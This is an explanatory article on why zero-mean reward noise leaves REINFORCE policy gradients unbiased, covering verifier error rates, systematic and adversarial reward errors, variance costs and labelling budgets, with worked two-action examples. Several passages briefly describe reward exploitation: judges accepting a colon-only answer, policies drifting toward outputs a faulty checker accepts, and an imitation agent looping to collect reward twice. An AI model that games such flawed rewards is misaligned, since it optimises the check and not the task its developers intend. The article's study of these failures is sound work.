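# Why zero-mean reward noise leaves policy gradients unbiased, and what it costs

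## What a policy gradient is and what counts as reward noise

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They adjust the system's parameters so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers have used them to train simulated robots and game-playing systems, and now use them widely to further train language models that have already learned to predict text.

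The rewards often contain errors. For example, a human rater may misjudge an answer, or a checking program may reject a correct one because of its format. The effect of these errors on training depends on how they relate to the system's behaviour.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In modern systems, this rule is usually a neural network, according to OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1*. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters and written θ. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

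A rollout, sometimes called a trajectory or episode, is one sampled run of the policy from start to end, with its rewards. Its return is the sum of those rewards. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them.

Language-model training is usually simpler than this, with a single reward given once the response is complete. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many implementations treat the entire response as one action and apply no discount. The definitions below use this one-action case, in which the reward and the return are the same number. The goal of training is to raise the expected return, which is the average return over everything the policy might do.

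### The score and REINFORCE

To raise the expected return, an algorithm needs its gradient: the derivative with respect to each parameter. The difficulty is that the reward comes from outside, from a rater or a game or a set of tests, and nobody can differentiate a rater. The way round this is to differentiate only the probabilities. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, r(a) for its reward and π′(a) for the derivative of π(a) with respect to θ. Then:

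expected reward = Σ π(a) r(a)

gradient = Σ π′(a) r(a) = Σ π(a) × [π′(a) / π(a)] × r(a)

The term in square brackets is the derivative of log π(a), which statisticians call the score. So the gradient is the average, under the policy, of reward times score. We can estimate that average by sampling actions and computing their probabilities, without knowing where the rewards come from. The score gives the direction to move θ to make the sampled action more likely, and the reward sets how far to move.

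The average score under the policy is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 for any θ, so their derivatives add up to 0.

The standard form of this method, and its name, come from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial, a REINFORCE algorithm changes a parameter by

α × (r − b) × score

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average change equals α times the gradient of expected reward. Current practice averages the estimate over a batch of K rollouts before taking a step.

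The baseline is meant to make the gradient estimate less erratic. It does not change the estimate's average if, given the prompt, it is independent of the action whose reward it adjusts, because a constant times a quantity that averages to zero still averages to zero. A common choice that meets this condition is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

Williams's proof already allows rewards to vary from trial to trial for the same action. The input, the system's output, and the reward for a given input and output can all be random, provided that the distributions of inputs and rewards stay fixed over time.

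However, the proof concerns the average step and does not establish where a particular run ends up. Williams had no general convergence theory, and pointed to a two-action algorithm of this family as an example. Its expected movement is always towards the better action, but some runs still settle on the worse one.

### An example with two actions

The smallest useful case has two actions. Action A has a true reward of 1 and action B a true reward of 0. A single parameter θ, a logit, sets the probability p of choosing A through the formula

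p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and B has the remaining probability, 1 − p. Differentiating the logarithms gives a score of 1 − p for A and −p for B. Suppose that θ is now 0, so that p is 0.5. The scores are then +0.5 and −0.5.

Half of all rollouts choose A and contribute 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the estimate. The other half choose B and contribute 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The average, 0.25, is the true gradient. With a learning rate of 1, following this gradient for one step would raise θ from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.56.

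This example is also the smallest nontrivial bandit problem. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among k actions, or arms, each with its own unknown average reward. The number of rounds is n, and the gap Δ is the difference in average reward between the best arm and another. Here k is 2 and Δ is 1. For two arms and one logit, the true gradient is p(1 − p)Δ, which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as the policy becomes certain of either action.

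### Bias and variance

An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate from data. Its bias is the average of its estimates over repeated sampling, minus the true value, and an estimator with zero bias is called unbiased. Its variance is the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance of its estimates from the true value, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

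In the two-action example, one rollout gives a gradient estimate of either 0.5 or 0. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, so the estimator is unbiased. Each estimate is off by 0.25, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. Averaging K independent rollouts divides the variance by K but would not reduce a bias. With a batch of 100, the variance falls to 0.000625.

With a baseline of 0.5, a rollout that chooses A contributes (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that chooses B contributes (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Every rollout gives the exact gradient, so the variance is zero. In real problems some variance remains, because there are more than two outcomes and nobody knows the ideal baseline in advance.

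### Four kinds of reward error

Reward noise, written ξ, is the observed reward minus the true reward, and its variance is σ². What counts as the true reward is partly a decision. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) take it to be the reward the designer intends. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer reached through flawed steps. This is an error if the designer wants sound reasoning, because the true reward is then 0, but not if the designer wants only correct answers.

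Four kinds of error need separate treatment.

An example of **independent zero-mean noise** is a fair coin flip that adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1 from it, whatever the action. Action A, whose true reward is 1, then gets a reading of 2 or 0, and action B, whose true reward is 0, gets 1 or −1. The noise has variance σ² = 1. With one reading of each action, B scores higher than A one time in four. Over many readings, the errors cancel and the averages approach 1 and 0.

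**Zero-mean noise of varying size.** The observed reward is 1.1 or 0.9 for A and 2 or −2 for B, with equal probability in each case. The error is no longer independent of the action, because it is much larger for B, but its sign is still unpredictable and it averages to zero for each action. Bandit theory normally assumes noise of this kind. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), each arm has its own reward distribution, and the true reward is defined as the mean of that distribution.

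The noise must have zero mean for each action in each situation separately. Suppose a rater always marks A down by 0.4 and B up by 0.4. At p = 0.5, these errors average to zero over all rollouts, so checking the overall average would not reveal them. But the observed rewards are now 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.2 and the gradient from 0.25 to 0.05.

**Random flips of a 0/1 reward.** Much language-model training relies on a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right (1) or wrong (0). Suppose the verifier makes random errors, rejecting A, a right output, 20% of the time (a false negative) and accepting B, a wrong output, 10% of the time (a false positive). A then earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.1.

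These errors do not average to zero. The error on A can only be 0 or −1, and the error on B can only be 0 or +1. What survives is 0.7 of the original difference. The retention factor J is the general form of this number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The rule behind this, from Gupta and Joshi, is that the average observed reward equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. The first part is the same for every output, so, like a baseline, it has no effect on the expected gradient. The second part multiplies the gradient by J, which in this case reduces it from 0.25 to 0.175 without changing its direction.

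Random flips therefore resemble zero-mean noise. Once the true reward has been scaled by 0.7 and shifted by 0.1, the remaining error averages to zero for each action, with a variance of 0.16 for A and 0.09 for B. Unlike zero-mean noise, however, flips can cancel or reverse the average update. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies flips with almost the same one-parameter policy, except that its parameter sets the probability of the bad answer. When J is 0, the average update is zero because right and wrong outputs earn the same reward on average. When J is negative, training favours the wrong outputs.

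**Systematic error.** An error is systematic when it depends on a feature of the output, such as its format or a keyword, and not only on whether the output is right. Training can then make that feature more or less common. For example, if the answer key for a mathematics problem contains "1/2", a checker that compares strings always gives a reward of 1 to "1/2" and 0 to "0.5", though the two are equal. This would push the model towards writing fractions, which is harmless. The same effect does damage when the feature makes a checker accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that some language models acting as judges have approved a response containing only a colon.

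Systematic error can be distinguished from random flips only when several outputs share the same true reward. If there is one right action and one wrong one, a verifier that always accepts the wrong one has a false-positive rate of 100%. If there are thousands of possible wrong answers, random flips give each the same chance of being accepted, while a systematic error makes the verifier accept some more often than others, and the policy can drift towards those.

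More data does not remove the bias caused by systematically wrong rewards. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which studies policies trained on learned models of the world and of the reward, proves that REINFORCE with such rewards estimates the gradient of the wrong objective. With K rollouts, the mean squared error is a variance term that shrinks as 1/K plus a squared bias that does not shrink. If the checker in the two-action example always accepts B, both actions earn 1 and the expected gradient is 0 instead of 0.25. The mean squared error is then 0.25/K + 0.0625, which is 0.065 with 100 rollouts and never falls below 0.0625.

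### Notation and the central claim

Papers in this area use different letters for the same things. The symbols here are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-action example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | parameters of the policy | one logit, now 0 |
| α | learning rate | free to choose |
| K | rollouts in a batch | free to choose |
| ξ, σ² | reward noise and its variance | depends on the kind of error |
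| k | arms in a bandit | 2 |
| n | rounds in a bandit | free to choose |
| Δ | gap between the best arm and another | 1 |
| J | retention factor of a verifier | 0.7 with the flips above |

The central claim covers the two zero-mean kinds of error. If the noise in each reward averages to zero whatever the policy did, REINFORCE has the same expected gradient with noisy rewards as with exact ones, and only the variance of the estimate grows. Timor and colleagues prove a version of this for multi-step rollouts, under the stricter assumption that the noise at each step has a fixed, finite variance and is independent of the states and actions up to that point.

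## The proof that zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged

The proof for a single decision takes a few lines of algebra. It needs more care for rollouts with many steps, mainly because an agent may react to the noisy rewards it has already received.

### One decision

Suppose that the policy chooses action a, with true reward r(a). The observed reward is r(a) + ξ, and REINFORCE multiplies it by the score of a:

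(r(a) + ξ) × score(a) = r(a) × score(a) + ξ × score(a)

The first term on the right is the estimate that exact rewards would give, and it averages to the true gradient. We still need to show that the noise term, ξ × score(a), averages to zero.

Hold the action fixed and average over the noise alone. The score depends only on the action, so it is now a constant and comes outside the average:

average of [ξ × score(a)] given a = score(a) × [average of ξ given a] = score(a) × 0 = 0

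The noise term averages to zero for each action, so it also averages to zero over all actions, whatever their probabilities. The same steps work with a prompt if we hold both the prompt and the action fixed.

The two-action example confirms this. Let θ be 0, so that each action has probability 0.5, and let the noise be +2 or −2 with equal probability. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Action | Noise | Observed reward | Score | Gradient estimate |
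|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | +2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The four estimates average 0.25, the same as with exact rewards, but two of them would move θ in the wrong direction. The variance of a one-rollout estimate rises from 0.0625 to 1.0625.

### What the noise may depend on

The proof requires only that the noise have a mean of zero given the prompt and the action, so it also covers noise whose size varies with the action. In the earlier example of ±0.1 on A and ±2 on B, the four estimates are 0.55, 0.45, −1 and 1, which again average to 0.25. The noise need not be symmetric either. An error that is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1 also has a mean of zero.

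For a single decision, noise with a non-zero mean also leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the mean is the same for every action, because it then acts like a baseline. For example, a rater who marks every answer to a difficult prompt 0.3 too low introduces no bias.

A similar result holds when the feedback consists of comparisons. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) studies training in which a judge reports only which of two rollouts did better. Some judges favour whichever rollout they see first. If the order of presentation is independent of the actions, the product of this error and the score averages to zero, and the expected update keeps its direction. Yu states that it also keeps its size, but if the judge ignores the outcomes in a fraction β of comparisons, only 1 − β of the original signal remains. Random flips of the judge's verdict, with probability ε, multiply the expected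 update by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 25% halves it.

### Rollouts with many steps

In a longer task, the policy chooses an action at each step based on the state (its current situation) and receives a reward. A rollout lasts H steps, and ξₜ is the noise in the reward at step t. REINFORCE multiplies the score of each action by the reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, each discounted by a factor of γ per step of delay. It leaves out earlier rewards because the action cannot have affected them.

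Theorem 2 of Timor and colleagues covers this case, under four assumptions:

- The K rollouts are independent, come from the current policy and have a finite length H.
- The largest squared score in a rollout has a finite average.
- The noise adds to the true reward. Its values at different steps are independent of one another and share one distribution, with zero mean and finite variance.
- The noise at each step is independent of all states and actions up to and including that step.

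The proof follows the one-decision case. If the whole rollout is held fixed, every score is a constant. The noise in each reward-to-go is then a discounted sum of errors that each average to zero, so it adds nothing to the expected estimate.

The theorem has a flaw unrelated to noise. A discounted objective weights the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the exact gradient needs the same factor on the term for step t. Timor and colleagues omit this factor, so when γ is below 1, their estimator is not exactly unbiased for the gradient they define, even with perfect rewards. Noisy and exact rewards give the same expected estimate with or without the factor.

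The assumptions about the noise are also stronger than unbiasedness needs. Each error only has to average to zero given the rollout. The noise can be larger in some states than in others, and errors within a rollout can be correlated. For example, a rater might be strict throughout one rollout and lenient throughout the next, as long as the strictness doesn't depend on what the policy did. The stronger assumptions matter for the bound on the added variance.

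### Agents that see their own noisy rewards

Fixing the whole rollout causes a problem if later actions depend on earlier noise. An agent might try a method, see its score and then decide whether to use the method again. If it does, the first score was probably too high, so the average error given the whole rollout is no longer zero.

The result still holds, but to prove it we have to consider the products of scores and errors one at a time. Each score multiplies only errors from the same step or later. For example, the score at step 3 multiplies the error at step 5. Given everything the agent has seen and done up to its action at step 5, the score is a constant, while the error is still random and averages to zero. Their product therefore averages to zero, regardless of what the agent does afterwards. This argument requires each error to have zero mean given the full history up to that point,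 including earlier noisy rewards.

The same conclusion follows from a more general theorem in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which states that a REINFORCE-type estimator is unbiased when observations and rewards depend on the entire history and the agent acts on a running summary of it. The proof assumes bounded rewards and finite sets of observations and actions. The theorem covers an agent that sees its own rewards if we count each noisy reward as part of the next observation. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) had already given an estimator for policies that depend on past observations.

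When the agent sees the noisy reward, the noise changes the behaviour that the gradient evaluates. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and an agent picks one at random in round 1 and sees the reward. In round 2, with probability q, it repeats its action if the reward was above 0.5 and switches if it wasn't. The rest of the time, it picks at random again. With exact rewards, this rule always leads to A, so the expected reward in round 2 is 0.5 + 0.5q, and training raises q.

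With noise of ±1, the reading is 2 or 0 for A and 1 or −1 for B, so the rule leads to A only half the time. The expected true reward in round 2 is then 0.5 whatever q is, so its gradient with respect to q is zero. That gradient is correct for an agent that must act on noisy readings, but it would be wrong for one that will later see exact rewards.

### Errors that do not average to zero

Let m(a) be the average error on action a. If it differs between actions, the expected estimate becomes

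true gradient + average of [m(a) × score(a)]

The second term is the policy gradient from training on the errors alone. In the two-action example, it equals p(1 − p) × [m(A) − m(B)]. Suppose a rater scores A correctly on average but overrates B by 1.5. At p = 0.5, the second term is 0.25 × (−1.5) = −0.375, and the expected estimate is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so training would favour B, the worse action.

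Proposition 2 in Timor et al. extends this to many steps, with an error that depends on the state and the action. The expected gradient estimate is the true gradient plus the gradient of the expected total error. The second term is a bias that more rollouts cannot remove, and it is zero only when a small change in θ would leave the expected total error unchanged.

A reward error that depends only on the prompt does not bias the expected gradient for a single decision, because the policy did not choose the prompt. In a task with many steps, an error that depends only on the current state can bias the gradient, because earlier actions influence later states. For example, if a cleaning robot's dirt sensor gives readings that are too favourable in one room, the robot can get more reward by going to that room.

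Some biases that vary with the action still preserve the gradient's direction. The main example is random flips of a 0/1 reward, which multiply the gradient by the retention factor J and so preserve its direction as long as J is positive.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same scaling for a verifier whose error rates can differ between prompts. These differences matter because all prompts share the same parameters. If two equally common prompts have gradients of +0.2 and −0.1 for one parameter, the average is +0.05. If J is 0.3 for the first prompt and 0.9 for the second, the gradients become +0.06 and −0.09, and the average becomes −0.015. The combined update then reverses direction, even though each prompt's gradient keeps its correct sign.

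### Constant offsets

The simplest bias adds the same constant c to the reward at every step. If all rollouts have the same length, each gains the same total regardless of the policy, so the expected gradient is unchanged.

If the agent can influence the rollout length, the offset can bias the gradient. Without discounting, the expected total error is c times the expected number of steps, so a positive c rewards longer rollouts and a negative c rewards shorter ones. Subtracting a baseline would not remove this bias, because it does not change the expected gradient.

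Two test tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments for algorithms that learn rewards, show how large the effect can be. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to keep alternating in the first and end the episode in the second. The tasks differ only by a constant offset of 2 per step, which is enough to reverse the best policy.

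The problem has arisen in practice in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In a common method, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. Depending on the formula, the reward is never negative, as with −log(1 − D), or never positive, as with log D.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example why the positive version can fail. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The classifier gives rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477 for these two steps, and close to zero for going back from state 2 to state 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77. An agent that goes back once before reaching the goal earns 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice. To fix this,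 Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the time after an episode ends, which would otherwise be zero by default.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested something close to a pure offset in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received log 0.5, or about −0.69, at every step and learned nothing from the expert. In the simpler grid worlds, where only reaching the goal could end an episode early, the agent still learned to complete the task. In tasks that also ended when the agent opened the wrong door or touched lava, agents with negative rewards settled on inferior policies, even with a working classifier.

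Language-model training usually avoids this problem by giving one reward per response. Adding a constant to that reward doesn't change the expected gradient, however long the response is, but adding a constant for every token would favour longer or shorter responses, depending on its sign.

### Corruption by an adversary

Zero-mean noise can affect every reward without biasing the gradient, but an adversary can do lasting damage by changing very few rewards, because it can choose each error after seeing the action.

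Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, let an adversary watch the training and replace rewards and next states as it likes in at most a fraction ε of episodes. They prove that for every algorithm, even with unlimited data, there is an environment in which the algorithm has at least a 1/4 probability of failing to get within ε / (2(1 − γ)) of the best possible return. This is because the adversary can make two environments look alike when no single policy is good in both.

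The shortfall in return depends on the size of the false rewards. Zhang and colleagues analyse natural policy gradient, a variant that chooses each step by fitting a linear model to the observed returns. If the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most of order √ε. For unbounded false rewards, they propose a version that filters out outliers before the fit, and prove a weaker bound of order ε^(1/4). Both results assume that expected returns are linear in known features and that training starts from a sufficiently varied set of states.

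The experiments used six simulated robot tasks. An adversary corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a constant of up to 64. TRPO, a widely used method similar to natural policy gradient, failed completely under the strongest attack, while the filtered version performed about as well as TRPO did without an attack. On the hardest task, TRPO tolerated multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. In a separate demonstration with a multiplier of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards.

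In the two-action example, the size of the multiplier can change which action the expected gradient favours. If the adversary replaces A's reward of 1 with −64 in 1% of rollouts, A's average falls to 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35, which is still above B's average of 0. With −100, A's average falls to −0.01, and the expected gradient points towards B.

### From one update to many

The theorem describes the expected update at a given θ. It does not imply that training with noisy rewards will, on average, reach the same policy as training with exact ones, because after the first update θ depends on the noise, and the size of the next expected update depends on θ.

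Noise can change the average second update, even though each update is unbiased at the θ where it starts. Suppose the two-action example starts at θ = 0, with one rollout per update and a learning rate of 1. After one update, θ is 0.5 or 0 with exact rewards, and 1.5, −0.5, −1 or 1 with noise of ±2. The average is 0.25 in both cases, consistent with the theorem. But the noise spreads θ more widely, and the gradient p(1 − p) shrinks as θ moves away from zero in either direction. The second update therefore averages 0.243 with exact rewards and 0.194 with noisy ones. Over many updates, such differences can lead runs to different policies.

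## How noise variance turns into lost samples

Zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes each estimate less precise, so training needs more rollouts to reach the same precision. The number of extra rollouts depends on how much variance the noise adds relative to the variance the estimate would have without it.

### The variance added to one decision

Even with exact rewards, the gradient estimate varies because the policy samples its actions at random. The law of total variance separates this sampling variance from the effect of noise. It states that the variance of the estimate is the sum of:

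- the variance, across actions, of the average estimate for each action; and
- the average, across actions, of the variance that remains once the action is fixed.

For a fixed action, the noise averages to zero, so the average estimate is r(a) × score(a), as with exact rewards. Its variance across actions is the sampling variance. The only thing that still varies once the action is fixed is ξ. The estimate multiplies ξ by the score, which multiplies its variance by the squared score. For one rollout, therefore:

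variance = sampling variance + σ² × average squared score

Averaging K independent rollouts divides both terms by K, so the noise adds σ² × (average squared score) / K. With many parameters, the squared score is the sum of the squared derivatives, and the variance is the sum of the variances for each parameter.

In the two-action example at p = 0.5, the squared score is 0.25 for both actions. Noise of ±2 has a variance of 4, so it adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the sampling variance of 0.0625. If the size of the noise depends on the action, the added variance is the average over actions of each action's noise variance times its squared score. Noise of ±0.1 on A and ±2 on B adds about 0.5.

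### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of noise-free rollouts that would give a gradient estimate of the same variance. If one rollout has sampling variance V and noise adds N, then K noisy rollouts have an effective sample size of

K × V / (V + N)

With noise of ±2, V is 0.0625 and N is 1, so the total variance, V + N, is 1.0625, or 17 times V. A batch of 1,700 noisy rollouts therefore estimates the gradient only as precisely as 100 noise-free rollouts.

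We can also calculate how many rollouts are needed to reach a chosen standard error, which is the square root of the averaged estimate's variance. The true gradient in the example is 0.25. A standard error of one fifth of that, 0.05, requires a variance of 0.0025.

| | No noise | Noise of ±0.5 | Noise of ±1 | Noise of ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 25 | 50 | 125 | 425 |
| Baseline of 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 400 |

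The baseline of 0.5 removes all the sampling variance, but with noise of ±2 it only reduces the number of rollouts needed from 425 to 400. Effective sample size is not a useful measure in the bottom row, because no number of noisy rollouts can match one exact rollout.

These figures also change during training. In the example, the variance from noise is proportional to p(1 − p), while the square of the true gradient is proportional to [p(1 − p)]², so the gradient shrinks faster than the noise as the policy becomes more certain. Without a baseline, keeping the standard error at a fifth of the true gradient takes 425 rollouts at p = 0.5, about 1,100 at p = 0.9 and about 10,100 at p = 0.99. With exact rewards, the same precision would take 25, 3 and 1 rollouts, respectively.

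Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a similar pattern in control problems. The ratio of the REINFORCE estimate's variance to the squared size of the true gradient typically rose as the policy approached an optimum. This ratio includes variance from all sources, so it can rise even without reward noise, and reward noise increases it further.

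Random flips of a 0/1 reward also increase the number of samples needed by shrinking the expected gradient. The earlier verifier, whose J is 0.7, scales the expected gradient by 0.7 and raises the variance of a one-rollout estimate from 0.0625 to about 0.082. Without a baseline, reaching the same precision relative to the expected gradient takes about 2.7 times as many rollouts as with exact rewards.

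### Rollouts with many steps

For rollouts of H steps, Theorem 2 of Timor and colleagues puts an upper limit on the variance that noise adds:

added variance ≤ σ² H W² / (K(1 − γ)²)

The noise variance σ² and the number of rollouts K play the same part as before, and H enters because each step brings its own error. The other two factors have the following meanings:

- W² is the largest squared score in a rollout, averaged over rollouts.
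- 1/(1 − γ)² reflects how far each error spreads. An error at one step enters the reward-to-go of that step and of every earlier step, so it multiplies a discounted sum of scores. The discount factors in that sum add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), and the variance contains the square.

The proof first holds the rollout fixed. The errors at different steps are independent, so their variances add up. Timor and colleagues then replace every score in each discounted sum with the largest score in the rollout.

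That last step makes the bound very loose because it treats the scores as if they all pointed the same way. But each score averages to zero given everything that came before it, so scores at different steps are uncorrelated and partly cancel. We can therefore replace (1 − γ)² with 1 − γ², which makes the bound 199 times smaller when γ = 0.99.

Suppose an agent makes the two-action choice 100 times in a rollout, with p = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and independent noise of ±2 at every step. For one rollout, the bound of Timor and colleagues is 1,000,000, while the exact added variance is about 2,900. Persistent errors add much more variance, about 171,000 if the error is the same at all 100 steps.

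Language-model training usually gives one reward per response, so each response has one reward error. That error multiplies the response's score, which is the sum of its tokens' scores. Because the token scores are uncorrelated, the average squared score grows roughly in proportion to length. The same reward noise therefore adds about twice as much gradient variance when a response is twice as long, if its tokens are about as uncertain.

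### What baselines can remove

A baseline reduces the variance that comes from sampling actions, but it normally cannot reduce the variance from reward noise, because that noise cannot be predicted from anything known in advance.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise for tasks with many steps. It splits the variance of the policy gradient into three terms, which come from visiting a limited number of states, from sampling a single action in each state, and from everything random after the action. The baseline appears only in the second term. Randomness in the rewards contributes to the third, so even a perfect baseline does not reduce it.

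Tucker and colleagues also measured the variance terms while training a simulated humanoid. With full discounted returns, randomness after the action contributed more variance than action sampling did once an ordinary baseline was subtracted. Even a perfect baseline that also depended on the action would therefore have helped little. They had not added any reward noise, so this limit on baselines applies to other kinds of randomness as well.

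A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) divides the variance into a part that no baseline removes, a part that depends on how far the baseline is from the best one, and a part due to noise. The best baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared score. In the two-action example at p = 0.9, the plain average reward is 0.9 but the best baseline is 0.1. Using 0.9 would raise the sampling variance from 0.0009, with no baseline, to 0.0576. Noise of ±2 would add 0.36 in either case.

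If the baseline is the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt, it contains noise too. With K outputs per prompt, this raises the variance from noise from σ² × (average squared score) / K to σ² × (average squared score) / (K − 1). The increase is 7% with 16 outputs, but the variance doubles with 2. Some methods include the output's own reward in the average. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the gradient estimate by (K − 1)/K, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

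Such a baseline does remove one kind of reward noise. If one rater scores all the outputs for a prompt and is equally strict with each, the same error appears in every reward and in their average, so subtracting the average cancels it. The baseline can't cancel errors that are independent between outputs.

### Better labels or more rollouts

Developers can often pay for less noisy rewards, for example by asking several raters or using a more careful one. With a fixed budget, they can then afford fewer rollouts.

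Corollary 2 of Timor and colleagues addresses this choice. Let c be the cost of labelling one rollout and σ²(c) the noise variance at that price. The number of rollouts is the budget divided by c. Substituting this into their bound gives

bound on added variance = c × σ²(c) × constant / budget

The best price is therefore the one that minimises cost times noise variance. Timor and colleagues work through three cost curves, one of which has three cases:

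| How noise variance depends on cost c | Cost × variance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, A/cᵈ, with d above 1 | falls as c rises | the most precise labels available |
| Power law with d below 1 | rises with c | the cheapest labels |
| Power law with d equal to 1 | constant | no difference |
| Straight line, reaching zero at a maximum price | peaks at half the maximum price | either extreme |
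| A floor that no spending removes, plus A/c | rises with c | the cheapest labels |

Averaging independent ratings gives a power law with d = 1, because doubling the number of ratings doubles the cost and halves the variance. The variance can have a floor when the ratings share some of their random error, for example because one tired person gave them all.

The corollary minimises a bound on the noise term alone, ignoring the rollouts' sampling variance and the cost of generating them. Both can change the answer. For example, a higher cost per rollout favours labelling each one more carefully.

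Suppose that each rollout gets m independent labels. Minimising the total variance for a fixed total budget gives

m = √[(cost of a rollout / cost of a label) × (N / V)]

where V is again the sampling variance and N is the variance that noise adds with a single label. In the two-action example with noise of ±2 and no baseline, N/V is 16. If a rollout costs the same as a label, the best number of labels is 4, and the variance is 26% lower than with one label per rollout. If a rollout costs nine times as much as a label, the best number is 12 and the variance is 71% lower. The corollary would find no difference between any of these options.

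By the same reasoning, the straight-line case changes if noisy labels are almost free and exact labels have a fixed price. In the example, one rollout with an exact label is as informative as 17 with noisy ones, so the exact label is worth buying if it costs less than generating 16 more rollouts.

Repeated labelling is already used with language-model judges, whose verdicts on the same output vary. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) samples a judge eight times per debate and uses each debater's share of the votes as its reward. If a debater has a 75% chance of winning each vote, the variance of its reward falls from 0.19 with one vote to 0.02 with eight. Averaging reduces only the randomness in the verdicts, so it doesn't correct a judge's consistent preference for a certain style.

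Not every output needs the same number of labels. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of queries among many answers to minimize the largest error in any score. One query may be enough for an answer that the judge scores consistently, while others need many. For a policy gradient, the size of the gradient of an output's log-probability matters too, because when it is small, an error in the reward has little effect on the update.

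*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) compares more informative rewards with more rollouts in language-model training. The method cuts off each response after 90% of its reasoning, has the model finish it eight times, and uses the average correctness of the eight endings as the reward. This roughly doubles the computation for rollouts. The paper compares it with ordinary GRPO using 128 responses per prompt instead of 16, which takes eight times the computation per step.

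The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, after training on mathematics problems:

| Starting model | GRPO, 16 responses | GRPO, 128 responses | Eight endings per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 91.5% | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 89.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the gain for Nemotron came from the first extra ending, since two endings already gave 94.6%. The advantage was less consistent in coding. On one of the two coding tests, the Qwen model scored 74.1% with 128 responses but 72.1% with the new method.

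Lower variance alone does not explain these results. Using 128 responses divides all the variance by eight, while averaging eight endings reduces only the variance from how each response happens to end. The larger batch should therefore have given the more precise gradient, but it brought little or no benefit on most of the tests.

The new method also changes what the model learns. It replaces some wrong responses with correct continuations, and its reward does not depend on how the original response ended, so on average that ending receives no training signal. Qian and colleagues used scores on the same tests to choose which version of each model to report, which may inflate the results for all the methods. Their verifier was nearly perfect on the mathematics problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about noisy verifiers.

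### Checking only some outputs

If checking is expensive, a developer might check each output with probability 0.1, multiply the reward of each checked output by 10, and give the rest a reward of 0. An output with true reward r then receives 0.1 × 10r = r on average, so the expected gradient is correct.

Multiplying a reward r by 10 with probability 0.1, and by 0 otherwise, keeps its mean at r but adds a variance of 0.1 × (10r)² − r² = 9r². For a reward of 1, the added variance is 9. Subtracting 0.5 before multiplying turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 0.5 and −0.5, which lowers the added variance for a reward of 1 to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 but raises it from 0 to 2.25 for a reward of 0. Subtracting a constant after multiplying would leave the variance for a reward of 1 at 9.

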